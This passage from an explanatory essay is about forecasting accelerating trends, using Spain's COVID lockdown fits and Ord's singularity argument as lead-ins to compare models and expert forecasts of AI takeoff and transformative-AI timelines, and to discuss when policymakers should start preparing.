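If the result is below 1, the epidemic shrinks. If it is above 1, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially, but at a slower rate, until so many people have had the disease that few are left to infect. Growth slows at first in both cases as people go into confinement, so the bend in the curve doesn't show whether the epidemic will shrink or keep growing.

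Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's figures for 1 to 29 March. It matched them well, but the plausible futures ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. In 26 per cent of the fits the lockdown brought cases to a peak, and in the rest it only slowed their growth. The actual peak came around 18 April. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, since things with a 26 per cent chance often happen. Spain also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. People can change what a forecaster is trying to predict, sometimes because the forecast alarms them.

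Passing the peak removed only part of the uncertainty. With data up to 9 May, the model's estimates of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 were spread over about three months, centred on the end of October.

Better data wouldn't have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated an artificial epidemic from the model, with no measurement errors, and fitted the growing part of its curve. The lockdown in this epidemic was too weak to stop the growth, but the fit still gave it a 3 per cent chance of succeeding, and the possible paths varied widely. They varied because the fit allowed for random errors, as a fit to real data must, and curves that look nearly the same early on can end very differently. Using more days of data didn't always narrow the range. Castro and colleagues ask whether anyone can precisely forecast the turning point and answer "No, they can't", although they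 accept that short-range forecasts can be reliable and that longer ones can give probabilities.

Technologies can slow in both ways too. The doubling time for components on a chip lengthened but growth continued, while clock speeds almost completely stopped rising. A technology can also recover, as pretraining at OpenAI did in 2026. In each case, a forecaster with only the curve would at first have seen the same slowdown.

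The forecasts for Spain's regions varied most where the epidemic was close to the threshold between growth and decline. Models of AI research have a similar threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Small errors in measuring the strength of feedback matter most near this threshold, and current estimates fall on both sides of it.

### Could measurements show that growth will run away?

Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither prove nor rule out a singularity unless we assume what happens beyond that range. The measured range always adds a finite amount to the time needed to reach infinity, so whether the total time is finite depends on what happens outside it.

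Suppose the speed of progress has so far risen with the square of the technology's level. If that continues, the level reaches infinity at a finite date. If the speed instead starts to rise only in proportion to the level, growth becomes exponential. Feedback can also be weak today and become strong later. Even a rising growth rate doesn't mean that the level will reach infinity at a finite date. In Ord's example, a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, but is finite on every date.

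This matters less in practice than it might seem, because a forecaster mainly wants to know whether progress will speed up a lot over the next several doublings, not whether AI would become infinitely capable. Measurements can help answer that question. Ord counts a feedback exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against. He also recommends checking whether the exponent is rising or falling.

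Such evidence appears sooner when the feedback is stronger. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the doubling time halves after 1/(p − 1) doublings. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| p | Doublings before the doubling time has halved | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 4 | 19 months |
| 1.08 | about 12 | about 4½ years |

Strong feedback would be detectable quickly, but it would leave little time to react. Weak feedback could go unnoticed for years in noisy data. Published estimates of how much more efficient AI algorithms become each year range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With that much uncertainty, nobody could detect that each doubling was taking 6 per cent less time than the last.

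Ord therefore suggests tracking generation time as well as capability, since shorter generations can speed up progress even if the gain from each new model doesn't grow. He proposes that governments could require leading AI companies to report generation time, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A company can time its own development cycle directly, without an agreed unit of intelligence.

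## What follows for forecasts of transformative AI?

Forecasts of when AI will become transformative can differ by decades depending only on whether they assume its progress will speed up, slow down or hold steady.

### Ten doublings at three paces

Suppose some measure of AI, such as its time horizon, has to double ten times, and the first doubling takes seven months. If the pace holds, all ten take 70 months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total is 7 × (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1, or about 46 months. If each takes 10 per cent longer, the total is about 112 months.

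| Doublings needed | Each 10% shorter | All the same | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 10 | 46 months | 70 months | 112 months |
| 15 | 56 months | 105 months | 222 months |
| 20 | 61 months | 140 months | 401 months |

Raising the target from ten doublings to twenty adds little more than a year if doublings get shorter, nearly six years if the pace holds, and 24 years if doublings get longer. Forecasters who are unsure of the target can therefore give a much narrower range of dates if they expect acceleration than if they expect a slowdown.

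The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. Their first three doublings take 19, 21 and 23 months, and METR's measurements of the longest time horizons can easily be off by 40 per cent, which is half a doubling, or more than three months of progress at this pace.

The number of doublings needed is also a guess. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon this would require, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years of work to one because he had found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That model's 80 per cent horizon was 70 minutes, so the change reduced the remaining distance from 12.3 doublings to 10.7, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead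 (2026) doubted whether any finite time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Researchers have published several models to calculate how the pace will change instead of assuming it. Tom Davidson introduced an influential early one in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ten times the computing power with software twice as efficient gives twenty times the effective compute.

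The model contains a feedback loop:

1. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in software and hardware research.
2. Research then goes faster, although improvements also get harder to find.
3. Better software and chips increase effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Davidson had to give the model two figures, the effective compute at which AI could do every task and the smaller amount at which it could do a fifth of them. The first figure came from estimates of how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. With Davidson's settings, the model's forecast for AGI was 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that, in the model, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and would become clearly superhuman within another year.

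According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast moved by about ten years because the inputs changed, while the feedback in the model stayed the same. The comparison with the brain is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much computation it takes to train a brain.

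### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced the comparison with the brain by a trend in what AI can do. It takes in forecasts of computing power and research staff, the trend in METR's time horizons, and estimates of how well AI does different parts of research. It then simulates three stages:

- **Coding.** AI takes over more of a company's programming until it can do all of it. Research speeds up on the way, but experiments still need computing power.
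- **Choosing research.** AI gets better at "research taste", which means picking directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at this and makes human researchers unnecessary.
- **Self-improvement.** AI continues the research alone. Doublings get shorter if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

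The simulations range from an explosion that takes months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The group has moved its forecasts substantially, first later and then earlier. Its April 2025 model predicted superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028. The December model moved full automation of coding to about 2032, mainly because the group changed its modelling rather than because of new events. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030.

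In August the group added a method that doesn't need time horizons. Coding uplift is how many times as fast AI makes programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, then

months until full automation = d × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

The first row below uses Kokotajlo's median estimates from the August update by the AI Futures Project. Each other row changes one of them.

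| Assumption | Time until AI can do all the coding |
|---|---|
| Uplift of 2 now, doubling every 5 months, 20 required | 21 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift of 32 required | 25 months |
| Uplift of 4 now, as in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months |
| Uplift of 1.04 now, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 months |

The target matters less here than today's value, which is odd for a forecast because the present should be easy to estimate. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and they conceded that their guesses might have been biased towards what they already believed. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not moved closer together as the dates approached. Lifland agreed that this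 was somewhat concerning.

### A simpler model

Thomas Kwa objects mainly to the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to a single input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model. One of them sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The columns in the table of doublings differ in this same assumption, and Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle which version is right.

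Kwa's own model has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. It applies the bottleneck formula to research and assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that they don't delay the rest of the work. The share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100 per cent.

In Kwa's median simulation, AI does 99 per cent of AI research tasks in 2032. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its current level by 2035. Kwa assumed that growth in staff and computing power would slow sharply after 2029, and ruled out superexponential growth unless the inputs also grow superexponentially. So in this model, AI can become transformative soon even without progress that accelerates by itself.

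The result depends on inputs that Kwa describes as educated guesses. The largest uncertainties are how quickly software gets harder to improve and how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa also doubts that anyone could test the model against past data, because AI did so little research before 2025. Every model of this feedback has the same problem.

### The November 2026 update

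METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's help had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Their August forecasts had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect this large by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

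Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending staff-reported productivity gains gives a date of mid-2028. In the forecasters' earlier simulations, half of the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 reached this milestone by February 2027.

The February date deserves the least weight. When a model gives an event a chance of less than 4 per cent and the event happens, something in the model is probably wrong, and the few simulations that predicted it may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

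Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the 1.7 figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to let them run more experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, with no extra help from AI. If such effects multiply, a doubled pace would still leave a factor of about 1.6 to explain, so the objection weakens the case for strong feedback but doesn't remove it.

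Tadepalli also finds the productivity figures implausible. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean that the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their staff to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers a gain of about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it probably understates AI's total effect.

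### If computing power grows more slowly

All these forecasts also depend on computing power, which may not keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, so the growth rate has roughly halved on a logarithmic scale.

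Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power. They put experimental computing into Jones's research equation in place of researchers, so algorithms improve at r times the rate at which that computing grows. If computing for training and for experiments grow together, then

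growth rate of time horizon = γ · (1 + r) · growth rate of computing power

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute. Their estimates are 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for r, so the time horizon grows almost as fast as computing power. If the growth of computing power halves, the growth of time horizons halves too.

A slowdown delays distant milestones much more than near ones. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every fourteen months after that. A milestone five doublings away still arrives after 35 months. One ten doublings away arrives after 104 months instead of 70, and one fifteen doublings away arrives after 174 months instead of 105.

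Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's own projections, in which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. They calculated that this slowdown would delay AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

To test the formula, the forecasters compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic axes, time horizons rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, but levelled off slightly for the largest models. If this levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, but two families are not much evidence. The forecasting model also rules out an explosion driven by software alone, because it assumes that extra researchers, human or AI, contribute nothing. When the forecasters added human researchers, halving the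 growth of computing power slowed the growth of time horizons by 45 per cent instead of 50.

Measured AI progress sped up after 2024, even though growth in chip sales slowed. Leading companies may have bought a larger share of the chips, or found better ways to use them. A company can't increase its share forever, but it can do so for long enough to hide the effect of slower growth in total sales.

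### Why forecasts differ by decades

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind, expect AGI soon. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Hassabis's forecast, and the news site Digg reported Legg's in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains a similar view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz is a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project.

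Other forecasts put transformative AI much later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the Internet.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
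|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks people typically can | more than 50% likely before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | superhuman AI researcher | a little under 50% likely in 2027 |
| Hassabis | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047 |
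| Experts on the same panel | the same | median 2050 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | large effects on the economy and society | over decades |

The forecasts differ partly because their milestones differ. Legg's requires only what a typical person can do. Hassabis has proposed a far harder test, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. The panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that proves hard for AI could delay it for years. The panel's medians assume that the milestone will be reached this century. Its members answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

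Forecasters also disagree about how far progress in AI research will carry over to everything else. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Tadepalli's sharpest criticism of the November forecast concerns the second claim. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research. Its findings don't show how AI would learn skills for which laboratories have little data, so they shouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks learning those skills will take a long time.

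Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute the third claim. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people and organisations work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and faster research does little to speed it up.

Someone can also trust exponential trends without expecting an intelligence explosion soon. The writer Ramez Naam foresaw the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people, but he argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that no such explosion is imminent.

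The reasons forecasters change their minds are harder to identify. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that Hassabis forecast artificial general intelligence in three to five years in about June, and in two to three years in October. The date at the middle of his range therefore moved more than a year earlier in four months. The report cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis also runs, as one reason. Such progress would be good evidence about drug discovery but weaker evidence about general intelligence.

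### What can we learn from quiet years?

How much AI has changed the world so far depends on the measure. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but economic growth in rich countries looks much as it did. People who doubt that AI will transform the world often argue that it has changed little so far.

Even where AI has had little effect so far, that is only weak evidence that its effects will stay small, because exponential growth and growth held back by bottlenecks can both look unimpressive for a long time before most of the change arrives.

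Quiet years do tell us something, though. Suppose someone gives equal chances to three possibilities: AI transforms the world within five years, it does so during the fifteen years after that, with every year equally likely, or it never does. As quiet years pass, the chances change like this:

| Quiet years so far | Chance that it ever happens | Chance that it happens in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
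| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 15 | 25% | 25% |

Each period that passes without a transformation makes it less likely that one will ever happen. But after the first five years, the chance of one in the next five rises, because less time is left in which it could happen. The figures depend on the starting assumptions, but the example shows that a transformation can become less likely overall and more likely soon at the same time.

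The opposite mistake is to treat quiet as a sign that a surge is coming. Suppose 100 technologies are quiet today and five of them will eventually surge. People will remember those five, but the other 95 will stay quiet.

This belief can also explain any observation. If nothing happens, the surge is still building. If progress speeds up, the surge has begun, and if it slows, the slowdown is temporary. To avoid this, forecasters have to say in advance what they expect and by when. Kwa's statement that any reasonable model puts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 comes close to such a forecast, but it makes an exception for progress that "hits a wall", which is what many sceptics expect.

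The AI Futures Project set a better example with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Readers can see that a scenario is too fast on some measures and too slow on others only if it makes specific predictions.

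### What each cause of late change should look like first

The possible causes of late change leave different traces, so a forecaster who favours one of them can check for it.

| Cause | What should appear first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential growth | Equal doubling times, with absolute gains that are small at first | Doublings that keep getting longer or shorter |
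| A threshold | Steady progress towards the cost or reliability of the older method, and early switching by the users with most to gain | AI passes the supposed threshold and few people switch |
| Removal of a bottleneck | Some steps get much faster while total output hardly moves, and work piles up before the slow step | The slow step speeds up and total output still doesn't |
| Stronger feedback | Shorter generations or larger gains in each, while staff, computing power and spending grow no faster than before | Progress slows as soon as growth in those inputs slows |

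Several causes can operate together. Feedback might shorten the doubling time, for instance, which would bring AI to a cost threshold sooner.

The most visible measure of progress is often the last to change. In AISI's hacking tests, the number of steps a model completed rose while the number of finished attacks was still zero. To measure feedback, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking companies what share of their technical advances AI produced. That share could rise for some time before a general index of capabilities moved.

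### Preparing early, and the cost of false alarms

If a response takes D months to prepare, and AI's abilities double every d months, people have to start when the level is still

2^(−D/d)

of the level at which they will need the response. For a law or a security programme that takes three years, that means starting at an eighth of the final level if doublings take a year. With seven-month doublings it means starting at about one thirty-fifth, and with four-month doublings at about one five-hundredth. At that stage the problem may look trivial, and an honest forecaster couldn't be sure that it will ever become serious.

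People who wait for clear evidence will therefore often be late, but those who act early will sometimes respond to false alarms. One way to handle this is in Anthropic's safety policy, where the threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. Such a rule gives more notice than one based only on measurements, but it depends on the company's own forecast.

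False alarms do more harm with some measures than with others. If AI progress turns out to be slow, better security at AI companies and regular reports on their development cycles will still have done some good. A long pause would have delayed medicines and other benefits unnecessarily. A company that buys data centres for a surge that comes a year late might go bankrupt, as Amodei pointed out. Repeated false alarms also make people less willing to listen to the next one.

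Lifland and colleagues think the danger is close enough to justify pausing or greatly slowing development of the most advanced AI now. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis thinks that laws written before people understand a technology will almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. Both concerns are reasonable, but if most of the change comes late, people may not understand the technology well until little time is left to write laws.

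Mowshowitz suggests that any plan should work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027. One way to meet this test is to shorten the time governments need to respond. They can draft emergency rules, train inspectors and agree in advance on what would trigger action, all without restricting anyone yet. If this preparation cut the response time from three years to one, then with seven-month doublings governments could wait until AI had reached about 30 per cent of the critical level instead of 3 per cent. That would give them two more years of evidence before taking the expensive steps, and a better chance of recognising a false alarm.
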